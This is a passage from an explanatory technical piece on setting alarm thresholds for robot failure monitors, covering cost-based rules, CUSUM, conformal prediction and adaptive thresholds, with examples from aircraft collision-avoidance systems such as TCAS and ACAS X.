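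If each alarm takes five minutes to handle, one alarm every ten minutes keeps a supervisor busy half the time. If ice then triggers 11 alarms among the 59 robots within ten minutes, the supervisor faces an alarm flood that takes 55 minutes to handle. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) warns that operators in a flood may miss important alarms or unintentionally ignore them.

### Grouping, priorities and a safe default

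If many alarms have one cause, the system can present them as one. During the outage, it could have replaced hundreds of questions about dark signals with one question about whether a district had lost power. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell its fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark lights don't need to contact an assistant.

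A wrong answer to a grouped alarm also affects every robot in the group. And the operator might overlook a robot with a broken wheel if its alarm is grouped with those of robots slipping on ice. The system should therefore group alarms only when both their type and their circumstances match, and keep showing any alarm that differs. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists related techniques from process plants, such as highlighting the first alarm in a group and suppressing a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement has sounded.

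Priorities determine which requests wait longest. Suppose 100 requests are waiting for five assistants, and each takes 30 seconds to handle. The last one waits about ten minutes. If it comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance, putting it first cuts the wait to 30 seconds at most. This works only if few requests have high priority. According to ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends a split of 5% high priority, 15% medium and the rest low.

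Neither remedy guarantees an answer in time, so each robot also needs a safe default for when nobody responds. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, gives the example in its letter to Markey of a truck that pulls safely off the freeway if no assistant answers. The equivalent for a pavement robot might be to move to the edge of the pavement and stop.

Stopping in place is a poor default if many robots may do it at once. Smith says a car arguably shouldn't count as highly automated if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way a human driver wouldn't. He wants the industry to add a minimum standard to its definition of a minimal-risk condition, the state a car must reach when it can't continue.

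A company can also reduce the load by taking robots out of service. Zoox says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. If each robot sends three times as many requests as usual, the fleet has to shrink to a third of its size to keep the load the same. Shrinking the fleet takes time because robots already on the street have to finish their trips or find somewhere to park. Reports of blocked streets in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its rides, so a rule for withdrawing robots should take effect while the queue is still short.

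## How is an alarm threshold calculated?

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to send fewer alarms to the people on duty, but the monitor then misses more losses of control. Engineers can choose the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed loss of control against the harm of a false alarm, by setting a limit on false alarms, or by deriving it from past successful runs.

### Weighing a false alarm against a real one

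Let p be the probability that the robot will lose control if nobody intervenes. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and B the net benefit of a real one, which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of the intervention. Raising an alarm gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

p > C / (C + B).

Suppose a false stop delays a delivery robot by 1 minute, and a stop just before it tips over saves 500 minutes of retrieval and repair. The alarm threshold is then a 1/501 probability of tipping over, or about 0.2%. At that probability, 500 of every 501 alarms are false, and the 500 minutes they waste equal the 500 minutes saved by the one real alarm. The fleet alarm from the earlier example is real only 1.9% of the time, but that is well above this threshold, so stopping would save time on average.

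*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) applies the same rule to collision warnings. One way to estimate p, the probability of a collision, is to simulate many possible futures for the vehicles and calculate the share that contain a collision. In one of the paper's examples, a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the alarm should sound when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

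A threshold as low as 0.2% requires very accurate estimates of the collision probability. Motro and colleagues show that estimation errors add at most (loss from a miss + loss from a false alarm) × typical error to the average loss per decision. For the delivery robot, a typical error of one percentage point adds at most 5 minutes per decision, but stopping every time would lose only 1 minute. The estimates are therefore guaranteed to be useful only if their errors are well below one percentage point. Random sampling error is manageable, since 10,000 simulated futures with a true collision probability of 0.2% would contain about 20 collisions, give or take four or five. Errors from an inaccurate model of how the vehicles move are harder to correct, because running more simulations doesn't reduce them.

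### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the monitor is calibrated, the robot loses control after about 0.2% of the moments when the monitor gives a probability of 0.2%. Most warning scores aren't calibrated, even if they lie between 0 and 1.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of failed and successful runs produces scores as if half of all runs failed. In a fleet that loses control once in 1,000 runs, the odds of a loss are 1 to 999 before the monitor takes any measurement. If an alarm is worthwhile once those odds reach 1 to 500, the measurements have to be about twice as likely before a loss of control as in a good run, which corresponds to a classifier score of 0.67. A threshold of 0.002, the probability equivalent to odds of 1 to 500, would set off an alarm in nearly every run.

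Checking the calibration takes a lot of data when failures are rare. Among 10,000 runs with an estimated probability of 0.2%, about 20 should end in a loss of control. Even if exactly 20 do, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) tries many thresholds on past cases that the predictor was not trained on and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The cases come from business processes such as loan applications and unemployment benefits. The method would also work on recorded robot runs, but only if they contain enough failures.

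### When there is less time to act

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues also allow for interventions that become less effective the later they come. Suppose a loss of control costs L, an intervention prevents a share e of that loss, and every intervention costs C whether or not it was needed. Then B = eL − C, and the threshold becomes

C / (eL).

The delivery robot's brakes engage 0.3 seconds after an alarm, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second stops 1.3 seconds after the alarm. If L is 501 minutes and the damage grows with the square of the speed, the threshold changes as follows.

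| Time left before the loss of control | Speed at that moment | Damage prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s or more | 0 m/s | 100% | 0.20% |
| 0.8 s | 1.0 m/s | 75% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 s | 1.6 m/s | 36% | 0.55% |
| 0.4 s | 1.8 m/s | 19% | 1.05% |
| 0.3 s or less | 2.0 m/s | 0% | braking never pays |

The alarm threshold rises as the time left to intervene shrinks, because stopping the robot late is less effective. The estimated probability of losing control usually rises too, so the alarm may still sound.

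The robot can also wait for another measurement, which does little harm while there is plenty of time. In tests on records of real business cases, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues lowered the net cost by delaying alarms until the predictor had confirmed them. Changing the threshold over the course of a case also helped.

If a milder intervention is available, the threshold for a severe one should be higher. Suppose the delivery robot can slow down instead of stopping, which delays it by 5 seconds and prevents half of the damage. Slowing down is better than doing nothing above a probability of about 0.03%. Stopping adds another 55 seconds and prevents the other half, so it is better than slowing down only above 0.37%. The threshold for stopping would be 0.2% if the robot couldn't slow down. Similarly, a bank might phone a customer if fraud is possible and block the card only if fraud is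 nearly certain.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

When the harms are hard to quantify or nobody knows how often a new robot will lose control, engineers can instead set a limit on the false-alarm rate and detect as many losses of control as possible within it. For each measurement, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the measurement is before a loss of control than in normal operation. It raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold, which engineers choose so that the false-alarm rate equals the limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more losses of control.

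The best alarm rule is not always a simple threshold on the measurement. For example, slow oscillations raise lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) and fast ones can lower it, so the likelihood ratio could be high at both very high and very low AC1 values. Calculating this ratio requires a reference for when control was lost, which may be hard to obtain.

A false-alarm budget can be based on how many alarms people have time to check. If a supervisor can check six alarms an hour and watches 100 robots that each complete two missions an hour, false alarms can occur in at most 3% of missions. This approach suits robots with no record of failures and alarms that are sent to people. The cost rule suits automatic interventions when their costs can be measured and the base rate of failures is known.

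A conventional false-alarm limit such as 5% is a poor choice if nobody has checked how much harm the intervention does. In the stop-and-reset tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 5% was about five times the break-even rate.

### False alarms per check, per run and per hour

A budget should use the unit that matters to whoever bears the cost. A supervisor notices separate alarms per hour, but researchers often report errors per check. The two are related by

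alarms per hour = 3,600 × checks per second × error rate per check / average burst length,

where a burst is an unbroken series of wrong checks. At 50 checks a second and an error rate of 0.06%, the humanoid fall predictor's 108 wrong checks an hour would nearly all be separate alarms if the errors were independent, but would make only about 11 alarms if they came in bursts of ten.

The same calculation can convert a target false-alarm rate into a maximum error rate per check. One false alarm per ten-hour shift means one burst of errors in 1.8 million checks. If each burst contains ten errors, the error rate per check can be at most about 0.0006%, roughly a hundredth of the fall predictor's. Estimating the burst length requires recordings of normal operation, so engineers may as well count the separate alarms in those recordings instead.

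If a robot works in separate runs, its alarm threshold can be calculated from only the peak score of each run. A successful run has a false alarm if its peak exceeds the threshold, however many checks the run contains.

### Repeated and combined evidence

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive checks exceed the threshold. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues choose the number of checks, from one to seven, together with the threshold. How much the rule helps depends on whether errors cluster.

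Suppose a robot is checked 50 times a second, and 1% of checks wrongly indicate a problem when the robot is healthy. If the errors are independent, sounding the alarm only after three positive checks in a row reduces false alarms from nearly 1,800 an hour to one every five or six hours. If each wrong check has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same rule reduces separate false alarms only from 180 an hour to about 146. In both cases, the rule delays a real alarm by at least 0.04 seconds.

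A monitor can also combine two scores, stopping the robot either when both exceed their thresholds or when at least one does. If each score alone stops 5% of successful runs, requiring both stops between 0% and 5% (0.25% if the two are independent), and requiring only one stops between 5% and 10%. If each score alone detects 90% of failures, requiring both detects between 80% and 90%, and requiring only one detects between 90% and 100%.

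Römer and colleagues' monitor FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds. They don't assume that the scores are independent, so they guarantee only the false-alarm limit of a single score, not the much lower product of the two limits. If a monitor instead raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, a total false-alarm limit of 5% could be split into 2.5% for each score.

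### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A persistence rule ignores how far each score is above the threshold, and a single low score resets its count. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total S instead. After each new score x,

S = max(0, previous S + x − k),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The constant k usually lies halfway between the average healthy score and the average score that the monitor should detect. Healthy scores keep pulling the total back towards zero, and a lasting rise pushes it up.

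Suppose a score averages 0 on a healthy robot and 1 on a failing one, with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, each check adds the score minus 0.5 to a running total, which resets to 0 if it turns negative, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 4. The scores 0.2, 1.1, −0.4, 1.6, 1.4, 0.9, 2.0 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.6, 0, 1.1, 2.0, 2.4, 3.9 and 4.6, so the alarm sounds at the eighth check. None of these scores is above 2, a value that even a healthy robot exceeds in about 2% of checks.

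Even a healthy robot will eventually set off the alarm, so engineers choose the threshold h based on the average time between false alarms. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these figures at 50 checks a second.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 seconds | 0.17 s |
| 5 | 19 seconds | 0.21 s |
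| 10.2 | 1 hour | 0.42 s |
| 14.8 | 100 hours | 0.60 s |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 0.09 seconds of delay. Even if false alarms are an hour apart on average, there is about a 15% chance of one in the first ten minutes. Robot measurements taken a fiftieth of a second apart are rarely independent, so false alarms will usually be more frequent than in the table.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off in the monitoring of clinical risk models. Raising the CUSUM limit from four to eight standard deviations increased the average time between false alarms from 10 to 52 monitoring periods. It also increased the average detection delay from 1.5 to 2.9 periods and reduced the number of changes detected from 41 to 38 of 48. The delay averages cover only detected changes, so they understate how much a higher limit delays detection.

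*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to VLAs that produce a movement by refining random noise in steps. The path from noise to movement is almost straight when the VLA is certain and tends to bend when it is not, and the monitor adds up evidence from this bending. The VLA calculates the path anyway, so measuring the bending needs no extra samples. Rao and colleagues set the alarm threshold from successful runs, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

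### Tests that stay valid at every check

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability of any false alarm during a run, however often the monitor checks. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate can't do this, because each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot's proof of safety still holds. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function V that assigns a danger value to every state. V is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next. If these three conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of V, so a robot that starts at V = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying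 inside.

If V is a neural network trained on data, it may rise on average in some states. A fault or a change in the surroundings can have the same effect. The monitor looks for evidence of this by betting that V will rise. It starts with a capital M of 1, and after each step

new M = M × (1 + λ × change in V),

where λ is the stake, fixed before the change is known. Suppose V is 0.10 and λ is 5. If V rises by 0.04, rises by 0.06 and then falls by 0.02, the capital goes from 1 to 1.20, 1.56 and 1.40. As long as V does not rise on average, no choice of stakes can make a profit on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α to α. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20.

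Cao and colleagues base the stake on recent changes in V and bet nothing if V has mostly been falling. They tested this on a simulated system with a valid certificate and a limit of 5%. From the worst of 1,000 starting points, 0.9% of runs set off an alarm.

The limit on the probability of a false alarm applies to a single run. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, each run could have a limit of 0.05%. The capital would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes about two and a half times as long if it grows at a steady percentage rate.

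Engineers can also vary the alarm level during a run. Starting with a higher level makes a drone's brief wobble after take-off less likely to set off the alarm. With a lower starting level, the monitor reacts sooner, but its false-alarm limit is weaker.

In the robot experiment, the VLA π0.5 controlled a simulated arm in three tasks, including putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers added six kinds of fault, including commands rotated by up to 180 degrees and a constant push on the hand. When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace.

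| Setting | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs among 180 faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 |
| Stop, impatient monitor | 137 | 19 |
| Stop, constant alarm level | 131 | 40 |
| Stop, patient monitor | 63 | 65 |

None of the monitors raised an alarm in the 30 runs without a fault, but with so few runs, a monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could produce the same result. The impatient setting raises the nominal limit from 10% to about 27%. Any such limit holds only if V is valid on the healthy robot, which its training does not ensure.

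In most of the exits that the stop failed to prevent, the arm left the box within two seconds, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. At least 54 of the impatient monitor's 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the box. Most of those runs were failing at their task anyway, since the arm completed its task in only 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. The stop therefore reduced exits but did not help the arm complete its tasks. Cao and colleagues leave CUSUM out of their main comparison, so it isn't clear which method would have prevented more exits.

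### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from successful runs without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Engineers collect n successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor, record the peak score of each and sort the peaks. For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the peak in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak.

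If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are above the 49th peak, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%.

With too few runs, the formula gives a position beyond the highest peak, so no threshold can provide the guarantee. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. FIPER had ten successful runs for each real task, so the lowest possible limit was 1/11, or 9.1%.

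The "+ 1" in the formula matters most in small samples. With 20 runs, a new run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding the 19th-lowest peak, not the 5% calculated without the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the most difficult part of a task. Suppose an arm's score is normally about 0.1 while it reaches for a cup and 0.5 while it grasps it. A threshold of 0.6 would miss a jump from 0.1 to 0.4 during the reach. A time-varying band adds a margin to the average score of successful runs at each point in the task, so its threshold might be 0.25 during the reach and 0.65 during the grasp.

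Römer and colleagues use one part of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment and another to calculate the margin around it. The margin comes from the largest deviation in each run, so the false-alarm limit applies to the whole run rather than to each moment. The resulting band works less well if the robot's timing varies. An arm that starts grasping two seconds early would have a normal grasping score while the band is still set for the low scores of the reach.

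### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a formal guarantee that the probability of a policy monitor raising any false alarm during a new successful run is at most the chosen limit. The guarantee holds if the run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs and is no longer than the time allowed for.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that produced random numbers could meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

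The guarantee also doesn't cover changed conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and different operators as reasons it may not hold in long-term use. For example, if AC1 rises as a healthy robot's propellers age, its later peaks will tend to rank higher than those from its first week.

The guarantee also does not apply to each threshold or each robot separately. The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that engineers might have collected. The true false-alarm rate is between 0.7% and 9.1% for nine out of ten such sets, and above 5% for 28% of all sets. To be 95% sure that a threshold stops no more than 5% of successful runs, engineers could set it at the highest peak from 59 runs. False-alarm rates can also differ between robots in a fleet. If nine robots raise false alarms in 1% of their successful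 runs and the tenth does so in 41%, the average is still 5%.

### Adapting to changed conditions

Some recent methods prepare the monitor for changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds altered images and instructions to the training and calibration data. *VLA-Scope* (2026) estimates from the first image and the instruction what kind of change the robot faces, and uses that estimate to predict failure. Both can help with changes the designers anticipated.

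Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, adjust the threshold while the robot is in use. After each successful run,

new threshold = threshold + η × (A − α),

where A is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it did not. With the step size η at 0.05 and a target α of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm.

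After N successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, even if conditions change. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successful runs, but 21 points after 100, which is too wide to be much use. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so the rate can be well above the target in one week if it is below the target in others.

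In simulations with a small vision-language-action (VLA) model, the adaptive threshold had a false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% over each test series. A retrained version of the *SAFE* monitor with a fixed conformal band had rates from 8.2% to 23.2%. However, when the lighting and the objects changed together, the adaptive threshold stopped between 19% and 37% of successful runs.

The threshold update has to leave out failed runs, because otherwise correct alarms raise the threshold, just as false alarms do. Updating after every run reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when it used only successful runs for the update.

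A new threshold can't help if failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones. Jadhav and colleagues found this problem in 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. After a switch to another task or policy version, an unchanged monitor scored a failed run above a successful one only 54% of the time, close to chance. The researchers therefore also refitted the last layer of the monitor's network after each run, which raised the figure to 66%. Before the switch, the refitted monitor did worse than the unchanged one (56% against 62%).

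These results come from recordings, in which every run continued to its end. If an alarm stops a run on a working robot, the monitor gets no data on whether the run would have succeeded, which it needs to determine whether to raise its threshold. One remedy would be to let a few runs continue after an alarm, but only where a failure would do little harm.

### One robot, three thresholds

Suppose the delivery robot loses control in one out of 1,000 deliveries, and its monitor gives each delivery a peak score x. In good deliveries, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In deliveries that end in a loss of control, x follows a bell curve with an average of 3 and the same standard deviation. This monitor is very good, because a delivery that ends in a loss of control scores higher than a good one 98% of the time.

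The threshold can be set by weighing the time lost to false stops against the time saved by real alarms. If each false stop loses 1 minute and each real alarm saves 500, stopping saves time on average when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999/500, or about 2. For these curves the likelihood ratio is exp(3x − 4.5), so the threshold is x = 1.73.

If the company's supervisors have time to check false alarms from 1% of successful deliveries, the budget gives a threshold of 2.33. Conformal prediction, with 50 successful deliveries and a 5% limit on false alarms, gives about 1.76.

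| Method | Threshold | False alarms in good deliveries | Losses detected in time | Minutes saved per 100,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.73 | 4.2% | 90% | 40,700 |
| Budget of 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 36,500 |
| Conformal, 50 runs, 5% | about 1.76 | 3.9% | 89% | 40,700 |

The conformal threshold saves as much as the cost threshold only because 5% happens to suit the time values used here. If a real alarm saved 50 minutes instead of 500, the cost threshold would rise to 2.50 and save about 2,800 minutes. The budget would save almost as much, but the conformal threshold would stay the same and save only about 550 minutes. The conformal threshold also depends on which 50 deliveries the engineers recorded, and could easily be as low as 1.33 or as high as 2.45.

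A budget of 1% would be the best choice if preventing a loss of control were worth about 84 false stops. A company that considers a loss 500 times as bad as a false stop should therefore increase the budget by hiring more supervisors or letting the robot handle some alarms itself, if the extra savings cover the expense.

The cost method is the most sensitive to a wrong base rate. If losses of control were ten times rarer than assumed, using the threshold of 1.73 would lose nearly nine-tenths of the possible savings. Unlike conformal prediction, the cost method also requires knowing how failing deliveries score.

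Engineers with some failure data can combine the methods. They can choose a target false-alarm rate by weighing the time real alarms save against the time false alarms waste, then use conformal prediction to find the threshold score that meets this target on the real robot. For the 4.2% target in the table, they would need data from at least 23 successful deliveries. If a real alarm saved only 50 minutes, the target would fall to about 0.6%, and they would need about 160 successful deliveries.

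## How do aircraft and cars set their alarm thresholds?

Aircraft and cars have had automatic alarms for much longer than most robots. Four of these systems show how designers chose a threshold and what happened to false alarms afterwards. They predict collisions rather than loss of control, but their designers faced the same compromise between early and late alarms.

| System | Predicted danger | Who acts | When it acts or alarms |
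|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | collision with another aircraft | the pilot | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach |
| Ground-proximity warning with a terrain map | flying into the ground | the pilot | about a minute ahead, then again at about half a minute |
| Auto GCAS | a fighter jet flying into the ground | the aircraft | just before a pull-up would come too late |
| Automatic emergency braking | hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | the car | typically a second or two before impact |

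### Kuchar's alerting curves

In the 1990s James Kuchar, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a way to compare thresholds before anyone installs the alarm. For each moment at which an alarm could sound, engineers simulate two futures. In one, the crew carries on as before. In the other, the crew responds to the alarm with the planned escape manoeuvre. The alarm is unnecessary if the first future contains no collision, and successful if the second contains none, so

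P(unnecessary) = 1 − P(collision if the crew carries on)

P(successful) = 1 − P(collision despite the escape).

Each threshold gives one point on a graph of successful against unnecessary alarms, and moving the threshold traces a curve.

Suppose two aircraft are predicted to pass each other at the same height. The error in the predicted height difference has a standard deviation of 5 feet for every second left before they pass, and passing within 100 feet is dangerously close. One pilot responds as TCAS assumes, pulling up at a quarter of g 5 seconds after the alarm and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute.

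| Time of alarm before closest approach | Height gained | Unnecessary alarms | Successful alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 s | 711 ft | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 25 s | 461 ft | 42% | 99.8% |
| 15 s | 211 ft | 18% | 93% |
| 12 s | 136 ft | 10% | 73% |
| 10 s | 86 ft | 5% | 39% |

The percentages are shares of the alarms in this one situation, not of all flights. Lowering the alarm threshold from 25 to 15 seconds removes more than half of the unnecessary alarms and lowers the success rate by about 7 percentage points. Lowering it to 10 seconds makes most of the alarms useless.

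Engineers can also improve the trade-off between successful and unnecessary alarms. If a computer started the climb immediately, an alarm at 10 seconds would succeed 99% of the time, with still only 5% of alarms unnecessary. If the prediction error were half as large, a human pilot warned at 15 seconds would succeed 99.8% of the time, with fewer than 1% of alarms unnecessary.

### TCAS II: a threshold in seconds

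The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is mandatory on large airliners worldwide. It measures the distance to nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, and divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the closest approach. According to slides by the US Federal Aviation Administration, it first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft when 20 to 48 seconds remain, then instructs them to climb, descend or level off at 15 to 35 seconds. The shorter times apply at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together.

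An alarm threshold set in seconds triggers at a greater distance when aircraft are closing faster. Two airliners closing at 900 knots are 8.75 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they would meet. If one aircraft is overtaking another at 30 knots, they are only 0.3 nautical miles apart at 35 seconds, and a small turn could bring them together immediately. TCAS therefore also alerts when aircraft are closer than a set distance, which ranges from 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles for the first alert.

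According to another set of FAA slides, TCAS makes the decision in steps. It first checks whether the time and the predicted miss distance are both below their thresholds. It then picks the direction, up or down, that gives the greater separation, and finally the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation. If both directions would work, it chooses the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. A filter also cancels the instruction if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally. The filter prevents some unnecessary alarms, and the preference for a gentle manoeuvre makes the remaining ones less disruptive.

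The designers also had to reword an alarm. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level-Off, Level-Off". According to the FAA booklet on that version, the new wording makes it clearer that the pilot has to climb or descend less steeply.

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the risk for jet transport aircraft at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. The rate had fallen by a factor of about ten since 1970, although these aircraft flew more than four times as many hours. The decline isn't due to TCAS alone, because air traffic control and its radar also improved.

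Because collisions are so rare, nearly every instruction must be unnecessary in the sense used here. Suppose collisions would be ten times as common without TCAS, and each aircraft received one instruction per 1,000 flight hours. In 100 million hours, TCAS would give 100,000 instructions and cut the number of collisions from ten to one, so about one instruction in 11,000 would prevent a collision. Pilots still have good reason to obey, because a collision can kill hundreds of people and a brief climb does little harm.

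Smith (2013) writes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, alerts so often during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often inhibit its instructions. This removes the protection when another aircraft is close by. Kuchar, who works at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, describes the system as safe but prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together. He says in the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that they do this more often now than in the 1980s, when engineers designed TCAS.

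### ACAS X: a threshold from stated costs

Engineers tuned the TCAS rules by hand over many years. According to Kochenderfer (2010), some of those rules remain although nobody remembers the reason for them. This makes it hard to adapt TCAS to aircraft that fly closer together, because changing one rule can have unexpected effects on others.

Kochenderfer proposed that engineers instead assign penalties to collisions and alerts and let a computer work out the rules. The FAA began formal research on this approach in 2009, which led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The computer needs a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. Such a model can include noisy sensors and varied pilot behaviour, which *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists among the main difficulties.

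ACAS X extends the cost-based threshold described earlier by also accounting for the actions it could take a moment later. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 units and an alert carries a penalty of 10. The chance of a collision is 3% if nobody acts and 0.1% if the pilot climbs now. The average penalty is 30 for doing nothing and 11 for alerting now (10 for the alert plus 1 for the remaining collision risk), so a rule that could decide only once would alert.

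But suppose that in 80% of such encounters the other aircraft levels off within five seconds and the danger disappears. In the other 20%, the chance of a collision rises to 15%, and a climb at that point would lower it to 0.5%. The average cost of waiting is then

0.2 × (10 + 5) = 3 units,

so ACAS X would wait. If the late climb lowered the chance of a collision only to 6%, waiting would cost 0.2 × (10 + 60) = 14 units, and it would alert now. The computer makes this comparison for every combination of height difference, vertical speeds and time remaining, starting at the closest approach and working backwards. It stores the results in a table, and the aircraft looks up the cheapest action during flight.

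The costs are penalties that designers can adjust to tune the system, and they need not be literal prices. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) aims for a system that is safe, operationally suitable and acceptable. A designer who finds that pilots get too many alerts can raise the penalty for an alert and recalculate the whole table. Everyone can see the value of that penalty, whereas the reasons behind some TCAS rules have been forgotten.

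Published claims about ACAS X's results are favourable but often lack numbers. The abstract of the Bulletin's *ACAS X Provides Next-Generation Collision Avoidance* (2023) credits the system with "dramatically reduced nuisance alerting and improved safety" but gives no figures for either. Kuchar mentions tests on millions of simulated near misses. Such tests can compare ACAS X and TCAS in identical encounters, which isn't possible in real flights, but their reliability depends on how realistic the simulated pilots and aircraft are. A review by Katz et al. (2025) describes validation results as crucial for persuading regulators to accept a collision avoidance system.

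### Ground-proximity warning: better information

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. After a series of such crashes, the FAA required ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners from the mid-1970s. The first systems relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. They warned the crew if this height fell too fast.

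These early systems gave many nuisance warnings, for example when the ground rose quickly below an aircraft that was approaching over hills but would clear every summit. Crews learned to check whether a warning was real before pulling up, which took time they needed when it was real. In 1983, 181 people died when an Avianca Boeing 747 hit hills near Madrid after its crew failed to respond properly to ground-proximity warnings, though nobody knows how much earlier nuisance warnings contributed to that response.

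The other problem was that the altimeter measured nothing ahead of the aircraft, and lowering the threshold could not solve this. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 130 metres per second, 300 metres above a plain, towards a mountain with a slope of 20 degrees. The ground below stays flat until the aircraft passes the foot of the mountain, then rises at 47 metres per second, so the aircraft hits the slope 6.3 seconds later. Even an alarm at the first sign of rising ground would give little more than 6 seconds of warning, and an aircraft flying towards a vertical cliff would get no warning.

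From the mid-1990s, manufacturers added satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, so the monitor can compare the predicted flight path with the ground ahead. A minute before impact, the aircraft in this example is still 7.8 kilometres from the slope. The crew gets earlier warnings, and fewer unnecessary ones because the map also shows which hills the flight path will clear. In 2000, the FAA made such systems mandatory for most turbine-powered passenger aircraft, and existing aircraft had until 2005 to comply.

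Crashes of this kind became much rarer among airliners as operators adopted both generations of the system, although better navigation, training and approach procedures also helped. The map provides a warning that no adjustment of the old threshold could have given, but a wrong position, an outdated database or a new mast can still cause a false alarm or a missed warning.

### Auto GCAS: acting after the pilot should have

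Ground-proximity warnings are harder to use on fighter jets, because their pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and may be unconscious when they need help. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

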